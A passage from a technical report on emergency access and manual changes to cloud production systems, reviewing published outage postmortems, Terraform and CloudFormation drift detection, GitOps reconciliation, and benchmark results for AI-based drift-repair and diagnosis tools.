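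Another Norwegian thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, simulated two scenarios in a fictional hospital system to compare decision-based access with limits based on job roles. Under role-based limits, a large hospital could not feasibly audit every override, and checking even a few percent took a great deal of work. Switching to decision-based access would probably reduce overrides and save staff time unblocking information they need every day. Because the scenarios were simulated, the result supports the reasoning better than it predicts how much time a real hospital would save.

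Medicine cabinets that dispense drugs electronically are a closer match to the pipeline gate, because a pharmacist normally verifies the order before a nurse takes the medicine, and an override skips that check. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, found that many studies described unnecessarily frequent overrides. The causes included confusion about which overrides the hospital allowed, poor training and queues at the cabinet. Proposed remedies include writing prescriptions in time, so that nurses have less need to override, and permitting overrides only for listed medical reasons.

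### What carries over to cloud operations

The hospital evidence is most useful as a warning that an override people need for everyday work is no longer an emergency measure in practice. Barrett and colleagues make the same point about servers. They write that repeated break-glass use for one task often means the normal tools need a safer way to do it, and that emergency use can become routine without a culture of careful review.

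Uninformative reasons would cause trouble in the cloud as well. A reviewer can't check a reason like "urgent fix", but can use an incident number to compare the change with what was broken. The number of emergency sessions matters even more. A team can discuss three at its weekly meeting, but a review of 300 would soon become a formality.

Hospital override rates can't be applied to cloud infrastructure. A hospital override usually lets someone read a file, so the main danger is an irreversible loss of privacy. An emergency cloud session may delete a database or expose a server, so even a much lower rate of use could do serious damage. Hospitals also have thousands of staff treating patients whose needs are hard to predict, while cloud emergency access can be limited to a small on-call group.

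Cloud teams have two advantages over hospitals. They can often get a second person's approval quickly (about a minute for a single command, according to Beekley and Bird), while a clinician treating an unconscious patient may have no time to wait for it. They can also automate a task after someone first uses emergency access to do it, but hospitals can't automate away unexpected diagnoses.

### The dispute over people's write access

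Some engineers want to remove all standing write access for people, which lets them change production at any time without asking. Czapiński and Wolafka argue that people repeat mistakes and team members come and go, whereas a fault in automation needs fixing only once. Removing standing access also limits what an attacker can do with a stolen login.

The opposing view is that emergencies need a fast route, and that people will find hidden routes if the official one is too strict. Barrett and colleagues partly agree, warning that engineers who lack a proper place to test will test in production and bypass the controls. The ticket queues that driftctl's interviewees described give developers a similar reason to look for another route.

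Google's design removes standing access but keeps an emergency route, so in practice the two sides disagree about how many people should be able to use that route, and how quickly.

Google's experience supports removing access only when a company has other good ways to make changes. When Beekley and Bird's team halved its approved single commands, it had automation and guided tools for making changes, and it kept improving both. If a company with little automation removed everyone's access, far more work would go through the emergency route, and its log would probably look like the Norwegian hospital's.

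A team at Google still rotates a few unusual credentials by hand, with a colleague's approval, because automating the task would save only a couple of hours a year. An absolute ban on manual changes would force the team to build a tool that takes more work than it saves. Requiring approval for each command keeps a check on manual changes without that extra work.

Cloudflare's outages are a reason to have a fast emergency route, and the hospital logs show what happens when the normal rules send too much work through one. Neither is direct evidence of hidden routes. The hospital staff used an official override that recorded their access. If some had borrowed a colleague's login instead, the log would have shown an ordinary access by that colleague.

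A company that removes standing access could test the claim about hidden routes by comparing three counts from the months before and after: emergency sessions (excluding drills), approved temporary elevations, and changes made outside the pipeline by all other identities. If emergency use fell while changes under old access keys or script accounts rose, people would have moved to a less visible route. If all three counts fell and repairs took no longer, removing the access would have worked.

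## Incident reports: people and scripts that changed production directly

The reports that operators publish after outages are the best evidence of what a bad direct change to production does. Access records can show how often engineers make direct changes, but rarely show the effects. In most of the outages below, someone ran a permitted command on the wrong target or on too many targets at once. A pipeline policy gate that checks Terraform plans would have stopped few of these outages.

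The reports contain little about credentials. AWS states that its engineer was authorised, and the other operators describe staff doing normal work with access they already had. None of these incidents involved an attacker, and every command passed the permission checks.

### Deleted data at GitLab and Atlassian

GitLab runs a service for hosting and reviewing code. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes engineers working late to repair replication, the process that keeps a standby copy of the database up to date. They had to empty the standby server's data directory and copy everything from the primary again. The copying kept hanging, so at about 23:30 UTC an engineer decided to empty the directory again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped it after a second or two, by which time it had removed about 300 GB.

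No check blocked this command. It deleted files inside a server, so it never went through the cloud provider's control-plane API, where a policy could have applied.

GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours. The storage bucket for daily backups was empty because the backup program was an older version than the database and failed every time it ran. Mail servers had rejected the emails warning staff of the failures. The team restored a six-hour-old snapshot from slow disks in the staging environment, and lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

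A pipeline gate could have helped GitLab recover the data, though it would not have prevented the deletion. GitLab had not enabled Azure disk snapshots for its database servers, and a rule requiring them is easy to write. But GitLab had left them off because it trusted its other backups, and restoring a disk snapshot could take days.

Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as Jira, deleted far more in April 2022, using a script that colleagues had reviewed. The company wanted to remove an old app from its customers' sites. According to Atlassian (2022), the team requesting the work supplied the identifiers of entire sites instead of those of the app. The deletion API accepted both kinds and deleted whatever they referred to, without a confirmation step.

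The reviewers had checked which API the script called and how, but not the list of identifiers. The test in staging couldn't reveal the error because those identifiers didn't exist there. The script then worked correctly on 30 production sites, whose identifiers the team had compiled before the misunderstanding.

On 5 April the script deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes. A customer opened a support ticket eight minutes after the script started, when nearly two-thirds of the deletions were left if it ran at an even pace. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script used the standard deletion process. Staff didn't confirm the link between the ticket and the script until 52 minutes after the script had finished.

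Restoring the sites took up to 14 days. Atlassian's backups limited the permanent loss to five minutes of data, but the company had no automated way to restore hundreds of sites into databases that other customers were still using. Its first method needed about 70 steps and 48 hours for each batch.

Atlassian also said in an early statement, quoted by TechRadar, that staff had run the script in the wrong mode, which deleted items permanently instead of marking them for deletion. Running the same list in the other mode, which was recoverable, would presumably have caused a much shorter outage.

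An infrastructure pipeline wouldn't normally handle this kind of deletion, because a customer's site is a collection of records in shared systems, not a cloud resource. A simple cap on deletions per run would also have been awkward, since the team intended to remove the app from hundreds of sites. A narrower, more useful rule is that a job meant to delete apps must not accept a site's identifier, and the deletion API is the natural place to enforce it. Atlassian blocked bulk site deletions immediately. In a November update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services able to delete and was preparing a delay for site deletions.

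### Mistakes with servers, credentials and network settings

On 28 February 2017, AWS's storage service S3 stopped serving requests in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains that an engineer was following an established playbook to remove a few servers while investigating a slow billing system. The engineer entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended. Two other parts of S3, including the index of every object stored in the region, depended on the removed servers.

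Both parts needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. The engineer ran the command at 9:37 am Pacific time, and S3 was operating normally again at 1:54 pm.

Removing servers is an infrastructure change, and a plausible rule would have stopped this one by blocking any removal that left part of S3 with too little capacity. The tool had no such check, so AWS added one and made the tool remove servers more slowly. A pipeline could enforce the same rule, but engineers investigating a live fault are likely to use a direct command, so the check is better placed in the tool.

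Cloudflare's outage of 21 March 2025 involved two steps that were harmless separately. The gateway for R2, the company's storage service, needs credentials to reach the underlying storage. In *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, Jones describes a routine replacement of those credentials, in which engineers create a new set, install it in the production gateway, and then delete the old set. This time they typed the installation commands by hand and left out the option that names the production environment, so the new credentials went to a development copy of the gateway. At 20:37 UTC they deleted the old credentials, which the production gateway was still using.

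The deletion took time to spread, so R2's availability did not begin to fall for an hour. For the next hour and seven minutes, all writes failed, along with about 35% of reads. At 22:30 the engineers installed another set of credentials, again without the option. Six minutes later they checked the production gateway's release history and found the mistake, and they fixed it nine minutes after that.

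A policy check would probably not have stopped the new credentials from being installed on the development gateway by mistake, because no sensible rule forbids installing credentials there. A rule against deleting credentials that production still uses would be more useful, but enforcing it requires live usage information. Cloudflare staff must now confirm in the logs which set is in use before deleting anything, and must use the company's release tool, which enforces the choice of environment. The approved route would therefore have prevented the outage by sending the credentials to the right environment, even if its policy checks had found nothing to reject.

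R2 had failed six weeks earlier for a related reason. A staff member dealing with a complaint about one phishing site took an action that disabled the production gateway, and R2 was unavailable for 59 minutes. Cloudflare attributed the outage to human error and insufficient validation during routine abuse work, which infrastructure pipelines don't usually handle either.

Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates for websites, had an outage after a network change. Its *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025) reports that engineers edited the network settings on its hypervisors, the physical machines that run its virtual ones, and restarted networking on each. They changed the right machines and the new settings were correct, but networking didn't come back after the restart. The engineers had reached a third of the production hypervisors before they stopped.

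Let's Encrypt's certificate service was completely unavailable for 45 minutes. The virtual machines that coordinate its databases went down in both regions, and a badly configured health check then stopped every job that used a database. The service should have been able to lose that many machines without an outage. The problem didn't appear in staging because the machines there already had the new settings, so nobody had needed to restart them.

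A policy check on the settings would have approved them. A rule that required changing one machine and confirming it was healthy before continuing would have worked better. Let's Encrypt is now bringing its machine configuration under source control, which would make such a rollout easier to automate.

### When manual changes meet an automated system

Azure Front Door, Microsoft's network for delivering and protecting websites, provides the clearest example of a harmful bypass, because an automated check had already blocked the change. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that a customer's configuration change goes to a few test locations before it reaches the rest of the network. A protection system called ConfigShield holds the change back if errors or delays rise.

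On 7 October 2025, a software defect produced faulty configuration data, which ConfigShield blocked. Two days later, engineers cleaned up the stuck data by hand. Their cleanup bypassed ConfigShield, so the data spread beyond the test locations and crashed servers, mainly affecting availability in Europe (about 6%) and Africa (about 16%). An unofficial copy of Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* puts the start of the cleanup at 07:30 UTC, the first effects on customers at 07:50, and the end of the incident at 16:00.

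ConfigShield differs from a policy gate in that it watches how real servers behave. The incident is still good evidence that skipping a check can cause an outage, since the check had worked on the same data. Microsoft now sends cleanups through the same stages as any other configuration change.

Manual changes at Harness, a company that sells deployment software, caused no reported harm until the pipeline ran. Staff had changed a backup cluster by hand during a disaster-recovery exercise without properly recording the changes in Terraform. According to Harness' *CI/CD Pipeline failure on Prod4* (2025), a deployment in January 2025 then removed several workload identity bindings, which let programs in a cluster act under a cloud identity. The main cluster shared these bindings, so programs failed in both clusters. Harness found the cause in 17 minutes and fixed the problem by redeploying,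 50 minutes after the first failure.

Harness doesn't explain exactly how Terraform removed the bindings. Since Terraform ignores resources it doesn't manage, the bindings were probably part of a resource it did manage. The staff had made these changes for an exercise, but Terraform can undo an emergency repair in the same way.

A gate had a good chance of preventing this outage, because the pipeline itself made the harmful change. If the plan listed the removals, a rule could have held them for approval. Harness said it would add drift detection and check the bindings before deployment. *Managed Services incident response*, a guide from the code-search company Sourcegraph, includes the same problem, a conflict between a manual change and newly merged Terraform, as an example of what can unintentionally delete cloud resources.

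### Which changes a gate would have stopped

The table separates two questions. A pipeline can only reject a change that it handles, and even then it needs a rule that fits.

| Incident | Kind of change | Check before the damage | Damage and recovery | Would an infrastructure pipeline handle it? | Rule or control that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, January 2017 | Data | None | Seconds; about 18 hours to recover | No | None in a pipeline |
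| AWS S3, February 2017 | Infrastructure | Playbook, but no capacity check in the tool | One command; 4 hours 17 minutes until normal operation | Yes, if engineers had to remove servers through it | Minimum capacity |
| Atlassian, April 2022 | Data | Peer review and a staging test | 23 minutes; up to 14 days to recover | No | Refusal of site identifiers, in the deletion API |
| Cloudflare R2, March 2025 | Credentials | Informal expectation that two people take part | Outage began an hour after the deletion and lasted 1 hour 7 minutes | Yes, through the release tool | Environment set by the tool; check that the old credentials are unused |
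| Azure Front Door, 9 October 2025 | Service configuration | ConfigShield blocked the data, then the cleanup bypassed it | First effects after 20 minutes; over after 8 hours 30 minutes | Yes | The existing check |
| Let's Encrypt, December 2025 | Infrastructure | None in production | 45-minute outage | Not until its configuration is in source control | One machine at a time, with a health check |
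| Harness, January 2025 | Infrastructure | The pipeline's existing checks | 50 minutes | Yes, the pipeline made the change | Approval for removing identity bindings |

Wrong targets are the most common problem. GitLab's engineer was on the wrong server, Atlassian's script had the wrong kind of identifier, and Cloudflare's commands went to the wrong environment. Policy gates have difficulty catching these mistakes. A rule against opening port 22 to the internet works regardless of the engineer's intent, because almost nobody should do that. But emptying a data directory is sometimes correct, and a rule can't check whether the engineer meant to do it on that server.

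A pipeline can still help by showing people the target before the change runs, but only if someone looks at it. Atlassian's reviewers studied the script without checking the identifiers.

Limits on scale and speed are more promising because they work without knowing what the engineer intended. AWS's minimum-capacity limit would have stopped the mistyped command, and changing one machine at a time would have prevented most of the trouble at Let's Encrypt. These limits often depend on facts that a single API request doesn't contain, such as how many servers remain or whether the last server changed has recovered, so operators have to build the limits into the tool or the rollout process.

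These changes can also do damage faster than people can react. GitLab's engineer spotted the error almost at once, but too late to make much difference. Recovery depended on what was lost. Cloudflare could install the correct credentials within minutes of finding the mistake, while GitLab and Atlassian had to rebuild data from copies.

GitLab chose to focus on recovery and on making it obvious which server an engineer is using, instead of blocking particular commands. It argued that a safer version of the delete command would prevent only one of many ways to lose data. That is a good reason to test backups, but it doesn't justify leaving out simple limits like AWS's, which are easy to add and can prevent an outage.

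### Approved changes that caused outages

Azure Front Door failed again on 29 October 2025, this time with ConfigShield in use. Tiwari and colleagues report that a different sequence of changes produced faulty configuration data, which passed the health checks at every stage. The servers crashed during a cleanup task that ran after the checks. By then the data had spread worldwide and had become part of the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for reversing bad changes. The outage affected connections for all applications on the platform, and reloading the configuration from scratch took about four and a half hours.

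Microsoft first gave a different explanation, that a software defect had let deployments bypass safety validations (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). The December account is more convincing because it identifies the step that failed and explains why the checks missed the failure. No engineer bypassed the approved route in either version.

Microsoft responded by making servers finish processing each change before the next stage begins, so that a fault of this type should show up within ten seconds. It also added stages and longer waits. A customer's change then took about 45 minutes to reach the whole network, up from five to ten minutes before the outage. Microsoft planned to reduce that time after adding more safeguards.

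In February 2025, an engineer at the monitoring software company Grafana Labs updated the encryption settings on load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among servers. A qualified colleague reviewed the pull request before the merge, according to Grafana Labs' *How we responded to a 2+ hour partial outage in Grafana Cloud* (2025). The change accidentally overrode a default value, so many services stopped requesting a load balancer, and Kubernetes destroyed the ones they had been using. The resulting outage lasted about 150 minutes and affected roughly a quarter of the company's cloud services.

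This change followed only part of Grafana Labs' normal process. The company usually releases changes in waves, starting with development and waiting at least 24 hours between them, but its system allowed an engineer to release this one to development, staging and production at the same time. An automated check now blocks any deployment to more than one wave.

A rule against deleting load balancers might not have helped, because the code contained no instruction to delete them. Grafana Labs already had deletion protection in Crossplane, the tool that manages its cloud resources through Kubernetes, but the protection had no effect because the Crossplane resources still existed with different settings. The company has started to protect the load balancers themselves. It also tried a new comparison tool on the faulty change, and the tool clearly showed the unwanted difference.

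Approved changes were still causing large outages in September 2026. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes two such outages on consecutive days, each lasting nearly six hours. On 29 September a planned deployment in Sweden cleared a service's caches at a busy time of day, and traffic to the system behind them rose to about 20 times its normal level. On 30 September a temporary restriction on operating system updates expired, and many updates resumed within a short period. They overwhelmed the control plane for network gateways in more than 30 regions.

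The UK Ministry of Justice had a much smaller outage after resuming a paused pipeline. Its hosting team had stopped the pipeline for an extended period to update Terraform's state by hand. When the team restarted it, the pipeline automatically ran an overlooked pull request and destroyed part of the network's routing configuration, according to the ministry's *Incident on 2024-09-20* (2024). The team restored the routing 11 minutes later by running Terraform locally, outside the pipeline.

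### Harmless changes and unpublished failures

Readers can't tell from incident reports what share of direct changes cause harm, or whether direct changes are more dangerous than approved ones. Nobody writes an incident report about a useful direct change made on an ordinary day. The ministry's local Terraform run is public only because it ended an outage. GitLab's snapshot is a similar case. An engineer had taken it by hand for a test, and without it GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of data instead of about six.

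Operators also choose what to publish. AWS, Microsoft and Cloudflare have many outside customers who expect an explanation when a service fails. A company whose internal payroll system fails for an afternoon has little reason to publish a report.

The Ministry of Justice's *Incident Log* reduces this problem by including small incidents, such as slow performance for 25% of incoming traffic. It covers several years, with quarterly average repair times ranging from 27 minutes to 225 hours. A log like this gives a better picture of ordinary failures than a collection of famous outages, but it still leaves out direct changes that went well.

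Comparing causes between operators is difficult too, because each operator decides what to blame. Harness put the manual changes first among the causes and resolved to prevent them, though it could as easily have blamed a pipeline that removed identity bindings without confirmation. Jones attributes the R2 outage to human error, while Atlassian writes that "people don't cause incidents" and blames systems that allow mistakes. Two researchers could therefore read the same reports and count different numbers of outages caused by direct changes.

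## How drift detection works, and how well it does in tests

Harness said after its outage that it would add drift detection, which is a common response to an unnoticed manual change. A drift detector compares the infrastructure code with what exists, so it finds a bypass only if the bypass left a difference between the two. The three main methods are checking the resources that the code describes, scanning the account for resources that no code describes, and reading the activity log. Each misses changes that another would find. Published tests suggest that AI agents can repair outdated code fairly well, but the tests don't measure how much real drift any method finds.

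Suppose an engineer makes two changes in the AWS console at 10:00 on a Monday. One widens an existing firewall rule for port 22, from the office's addresses to 0.0.0.0/0. The other creates a database. Terraform manages the firewall group and its rules, but no code describes the database.

### Comparing the code with the resources it describes

`terraform plan` finds drift in three steps:

1. Terraform reads its state file to get the list of resources it manages.
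2. It requests the current attributes of each one from the provider, a step called a refresh.
3. It compares the results with the configuration files and lists the actions that would remove any differences.

For the widened rule, the plan includes a change back to the office's address range. The database isn't in the state file, so it doesn't appear in the plan.

A refresh-only plan compares the live resources with the state file without proposing changes to the resources. HashiCorp's *New Terraform Planning Options* demonstrates this with a few subnets that someone removes in the AWS console. The refresh-only plan detects the removal, and Terraform prompts the user to approve an update to the state file. Approving it changes only Terraform's record. In the port 22 example, the port would stay open and the code would still declare the office range, so the next ordinary plan would propose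 the same correction.

Terraform can also skip the refresh, which makes plans faster in large workspaces but leaves them unable to detect drift.

A refresh can also report changes that never happened. HashiCorp's tutorial *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state* points Terraform at the wrong AWS region, and Terraform reports changes "made outside of Terraform" although nobody has changed the server. HashiCorp's *terraform refresh command* warns that wrong credentials can make every resource look deleted. The older refresh command would then remove all the resources from Terraform's records without a confirmation prompt. The resources would keep running, but Terraform would no longer manage them.

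A plan finds drift only when someone runs it, so HCP Terraform offers scheduled checks in its Standard and Premium editions. HashiCorp's *Health* gives the example of a check every 24 hours, counted from the last apply or the last check, whichever is more recent. The interval differs between releases. One older version of the documentation from HashiCorp gives it as about 24 hours, and another from HashiCorp gives about four. The schedule also has gaps:

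- If the latest run failed, or someone cancelled or discarded it, checks stop until a run succeeds. Even a failed trial plan stops them.
- Starting a new run cancels a check in progress, so a workspace with frequent runs may go unchecked.
- Workspaces in local execution mode get no checks. Sentinel policies don't run there either, so a team that applies Terraform from laptops loses both.

The pause after a failed run is especially awkward, because failed deployments and emergency fixes often happen during the same outage.

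HCP Terraform's check also ignores what HashiCorp calls state drift, meaning outside changes that don't conflict with the code. A firewall rule added by hand can be one of these changes, because Terraform lets engineers declare each rule separately from its group. When they do, the code has no complete list of permitted rules for the new rule to conflict with. This may be why driftctl's interviewees got no warning about the temporary rule that opened their network to the internet.

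CloudFormation has a similar check that compares the values in a template with the live resources. When AWS launched it, the company cited quick fixes to server types and permissions made outside CloudFormation among its reasons. According to AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection*, the check covers only values that the template or its parameters set explicitly. It leaves out nested stacks, passwords and the source code of Lambda functions, and it can be wrong about firewall rules that another stack attaches. It can also raise false alarms, for instance when a template specifies 1024 MB and the service reports 1 GB.

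CloudFormation labels a stack IN_SYNC when drift detection finds no drift, but also when none of the stack's resources support drift detection. Someone has to start each check, unless the organisation uses AWS's *cloudformation-stack-drift-detection-check* rule, which runs the check periodically and after configuration changes.

### Scanning the whole account

To find the database, a tool has to search for resources it has no record of. It lists the resources of each type in each region, compares them with the state files, and reports any that the files don't include.

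Yang and colleagues name Firefly and Env0 as commercial tools that scan this way. They argue that keeping such an inventory current takes constant API calls, can exceed the provider's request limits, and delays detection. They made this argument as part of their case for their own log-based system, and didn't measure these effects.

HCP Terraform's search feature does part of this work. An engineer chooses the resource types and filters, and the service labels each result managed, unmanaged or unknown. A search that includes databases would list the new database as unmanaged. It would correctly list the firewall group as managed, but would not show that port 22 is open to the internet.

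According to HashiCorp's *Search and import resources*, a search is limited by the resource types that the provider plug-in can list, the account and region, the permissions of the credentials, the filters, and a cap on results. An overly narrow filter can miss the resources the search is meant to find. For example, the sample query in HashiCorp's *terraform search and import find resources and bring them into terraform* looks for running servers in one region whose "ManagedBy" tag is set to "unmanaged". It finds only servers that someone has already labelled, and an engineer who starts a server by hand in a hurry is unlikely to add that tag.

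Recent versions can also check the results against an organisation's policies. These policy results are informational, so even failing a mandatory policy doesn't block anything. If the new database lacked encryption, the search could report that, but the database would keep running.

### Reading the activity log

A log-based detector examines requests instead of resources. CloudTrail records one event for the firewall edit and another for the new database, each with the caller's identity. The detector filters the log much as an analyst would to calculate a bypass rate. It can then send an alert about the remaining requests, as Tetelman's does, or compare them with the code.

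This finds both of Monday's changes, usually within minutes, and identifies who made them. It would find the open port even if the engineer closed it an hour later.

Much of drift detection consists of discarding irrelevant events. In the largest project that Yang and colleagues tested, the average log contained about 3,736 events, of which about eight changed anything. The language model that labelled those changes became much less accurate when a batch held more than 140, and the researchers used batches of 40.

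A log search also finds only the operations it lists. The Elastic query for open ports searches for AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress, which adds a rule. It would miss a change that widens an existing rule through a different operation, ModifySecurityGroupRules.

Some changes leave no useful event in a log. GitLab's engineer deleted files inside a server, which doesn't involve the control-plane API. When Azure changed a default authentication setting and locked out one of driftctl's interviewees, the customer had made no request. Logs also don't cover resources created before logging began.

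| Method | Widened port 22 rule | New database | Usual interval | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare code with managed resources | Found | Missed | When someone runs it, or every 24 hours in HashiCorp's example | Higher product editions for scheduled checks; a refresh of every resource |
| Scan the account | Listed as managed, possibly without the change | Found, if the scan covers its type, account and region | When someone runs a search; frequent in commercial tools | API calls for every type and region; subscription fees |
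| Read the activity log | Found, with the caller | Found, with the caller | Minutes | Filtering noise and maintaining the list of exclusions |

### Restoring the declared state or adopting the change

Once a team has found drift, it can either restore the state declared in the code or update the code to match the change. The choice is easy for the firewall rule, so the team applies the existing code and Terraform narrows the rule to the office's addresses again.

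Applying the code doesn't affect the database, because Terraform changes only the resources it manages. The team has to delete the database by hand or bring it under Terraform's management. For the second option, HCP Terraform can generate code describing the database and an import block that links the code to the existing resource. An engineer copies both into the repository, corrects them if necessary and runs a plan. The pipeline's policies apply to that plan, so a mandatory rule can reject the import, but by then the database has already run for days without a check.

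Restoring the declared state automatically is risky because drift detection doesn't show whether a change was a mistake or a repair. AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* describes a template that sets a Lambda function's memory to 128 MB. During an outage, an engineer raises it to 512 MB in the console. Later, a developer who doesn't know about the increase changes the template to 256 MB and deploys it. This halves the live function's memory, and the outage may return.

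A reviewer could easily approve that deployment, because a standard CloudFormation change set, which previews a deployment, compares only the old and new templates. It would show memory rising from 128 MB to 256 MB, when the deployment would actually cut it from 512 MB to 256 MB.

In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced drift-aware change sets, which compare the new template, the previous template and the live resource. With one, the developer would see the cut before deploying and could set the template to 512 MB instead. In another AWS example, a developer opens port 22 for debugging and forgets to close it. A standard change set shows no changes because the template is the same, while a drift-aware one lists the port rule for removal.

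A drift-aware change set brings the whole stack into line with the template, including resources that the developer didn't edit. Someone deploying a small fix on Friday could therefore reverse three manual repairs from earlier in the week, all of which would appear in the preview. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* describes several exceptions:

- CloudFormation leaves alone properties that AWS services manage, such as the number of servers in an autoscaling group. It also keeps tags that the template doesn't mention.
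- It compares passwords and other secrets with the previous deployment because it can't read the live values.
- For 27 resource types it compares only the templates. One of them is the resource that lets an outside identity provider's users into an account, where an unnoticed change could be serious.
- A firewall rule that another stack attached counts as drift, so a deployment can remove a rule that colleagues reviewed and approved.

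If a deployment fails, CloudFormation returns the resources to their actual condition before it began, which keeps any emergency fix in place.

### Continuous reconciliation with Argo CD and Flux

Some teams remove drift continuously through a practice called GitOps. They store the desired state in Git, a version-control system, and software keeps the running system in line with it. Argo CD and Flux do this for Kubernetes. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) describes Argo CD as a controller that compares running applications with the target state in Git. *Accelerating Control Systems with GitOps* (2025) says that Flux monitors the repository and applies updates automatically.

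Argo CD reverses manual edits only if the team has turned on the self-heal setting. Otherwise, it reports that the application no longer matches Git, and the team decides whether to reverse the edits.

Software that quickly reverses manual edits shortens accidental exposures, but it can also undo an emergency fix during the emergency. If an engineer adds copies of an overloaded service by hand, the software may remove them within minutes. To keep them, the engineer has to commit the new number to Git or pause reconciliation first. A team that uses these tools needs a fast way to do one or the other, and on-call engineers need to know about it before an outage.

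Both tools normally leave alone objects that were never in Git, so a service that someone creates by hand in the cluster can remain, like the database. They also wouldn't correct the AWS firewall rule unless the cluster managed it through a tool such as Crossplane.

Most speed tests of these tools measure something other than how fast they reverse manual changes. *Performance Evaluation of Intent-Based Networking Scenarios* (2025) timed Argo CD, Flux and ConfigSync, but it did so by generating new configurations for them to deploy. It therefore measured how fast the tools apply an approved change, which may differ from how fast they reverse a manual one.

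### Tests of automatic code repair

The largest test is of NSync, a tool Yang and colleagues built to automate adoption, the slow part of reconciliation. NSync reads the activity log, works out what changed and edits the Terraform code to match. They tested it on 372 drift scenarios in five public projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. Many scenarios came from AWS operating procedures, such as turning on monitoring for a server.

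They needed a correct answer to mark each repair against, so they didn't make the changes by hand:

1. A language model turned each scenario into an altered copy of the project's Terraform code.
2. The researchers deployed the copy to confirm that it worked, then reset the infrastructure.
3. They applied the copy from a separate workspace, so the original workspace had no record of the change.
4. NSync received the original code and the log, and tried to repair the code.
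5. A repair counted as correct if Terraform then found nothing left to do except import the new resources.

The baseline was an agent that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ordinary tools for editing files and running commands.

| | NSync | Baseline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct within three tries | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Correct on the first try | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Average tokens (units of text) processed per repair | 0.47 million | 0.69 million |

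The first-try result is closer to what a team would experience. The three-try score counts a success if any of the three repairs is correct, and the researchers used an answer key to identify it, which an engineer wouldn't have. Terraform can show whether the managed resources still differ from the code, but someone would have to check everything else, and one repair in five would be wrong.

Much of the improvement came from how NSync presents the problem. Because `terraform plan` treats the code as correct, the baseline agent sometimes decided to apply the old code, which would have undone the change it was supposed to preserve. NSync has a tool that lists only the drifted resources and where they appear in the code. Without that tool, NSync's three-try score on one project fell from 0.98 to 0.60.

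NSync instead treats every change as one the team wants to keep. It would copy the widened port 22 rule, which allows 0.0.0.0/0, into the code. Yang and colleagues leave separating good changes from bad ones to future work. Until someone solves that problem, NSync's repairs should go through a pull request and the policy gate, where a policy check on port 22 could still reject this one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so a current model would probably score higher. The baseline might gain more than NSync, since it has more room to improve.

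### Tests with faulty tools and too many alerts

A detector can also fail because its tools return bad information. *RIVA* tests a system of the same name that tries to avoid this by checking each fact in more than one way. One AI agent chooses a property to verify, such as whether a server is reachable, and a second writes and runs a command to check it. The first agent can reach a conclusion only after a set number of different checks, normally two.

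The researchers compared RIVA with a standard single agent on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark that injects faults into small cloud systems. In some runs, they made one tool return an empty result without an error message.

| | Single agent | RIVA, two checks |
|---|---|---|
| All tools working | 28.0% | 43.8% |
| One tool broken (average) | 27.3% | 50.0% |

RIVA did better with a broken tool than with working ones, which makes the exact percentages hard to trust. A broken tool may sometimes help by removing a distraction. For instance, the single agent's score on detection tasks rose from 50% to 62.5% when its log tool returned nothing. But each task ran only five times, so chance could also explain some of the difference.

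With one check instead of two, RIVA did about as well as the single agent. With three, it scored zero, because the benchmark didn't offer three ways to check the same thing and the system kept looking until it ran out of steps.

These tasks involve noticing, locating and diagnosing faults, so the scores don't measure how often configuration drift is detected. The paper calls for a benchmark closer to real infrastructure-as-code deployments. Its idea of a second check is still useful for ordinary detectors. A scan with the wrong region or too few permissions may return no unmanaged resources, and a team could wrongly conclude that none exist. A company could test for this by creating a harmless unmanaged resource and confirming that the scan reports it.

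People can miss a serious change when there are too many alerts. In *Demo*, Bhagvanthakur (2026) presents tfdrift, a tool that runs `terraform plan` and sorts the differences into four levels of severity. For example, it rates changes to firewall rules and permissions as critical and changes to tags as low.

The test injected 62 drift events into an AWS sandbox: 34 from autoscaling, 11 operational changes, 9 metadata changes and 8 security changes. Showing only events with the tool's two highest ratings cut the alerts from 62 to 17, or by 73%. Those 17 included seven of the eight security changes, or 87.5%, although the paper gives the figure as 94%. The tool rated the eighth, a change to a Lambda function's runtime, as medium.

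The 73% reduction in alerts depends heavily on the mix of events. Ignoring only autoscaling events would have removed 55% of the alerts, so a team with little autoscaling can expect a smaller reduction. The security result is also fragile because a single event changes it by 12.5 percentage points.

tfdrift rates a change by the attribute and not by its new value. Opening port 22 to the internet therefore gets the same rating as closing it. Making the tool consider values is on the list of future work, and would probably help more than further tuning of the levels.

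The scan success rate is a less prominent result, but it may matter more to teams setting up detection. At first, 80% of the test workspaces failed to scan because their variable files were missing. Once tfdrift could find those files, 85% scanned successfully. At that rate, a team with 150 workspaces would still have about 22 unchecked.

### What injected drift leaves out

Researchers can score a tool on drift they inject because they know exactly what they changed. These tests don't measure how often real drift happens or which kinds are most common. In the tfdrift test, for example, autoscaling caused more than half the events because the test included 34 autoscaling events.

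The injected changes are also tidier than real ones. NSync was tested on one scenario at a time, each with an average of eight to ten calls that made changes, and the researchers reset the infrastructure between scenarios. A real log may contain a month of overlapping work by 20 people, along with the pipeline's own deployments. The researchers also used Terraform to make the test changes, so the tests include only changes Terraform can express and leave out the false starts of someone working by hand in a console.

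The tests also don't show whether anyone would act on an alert. A team that receives 17 alerts may investigate all of them, or may have stopped reading alerts.

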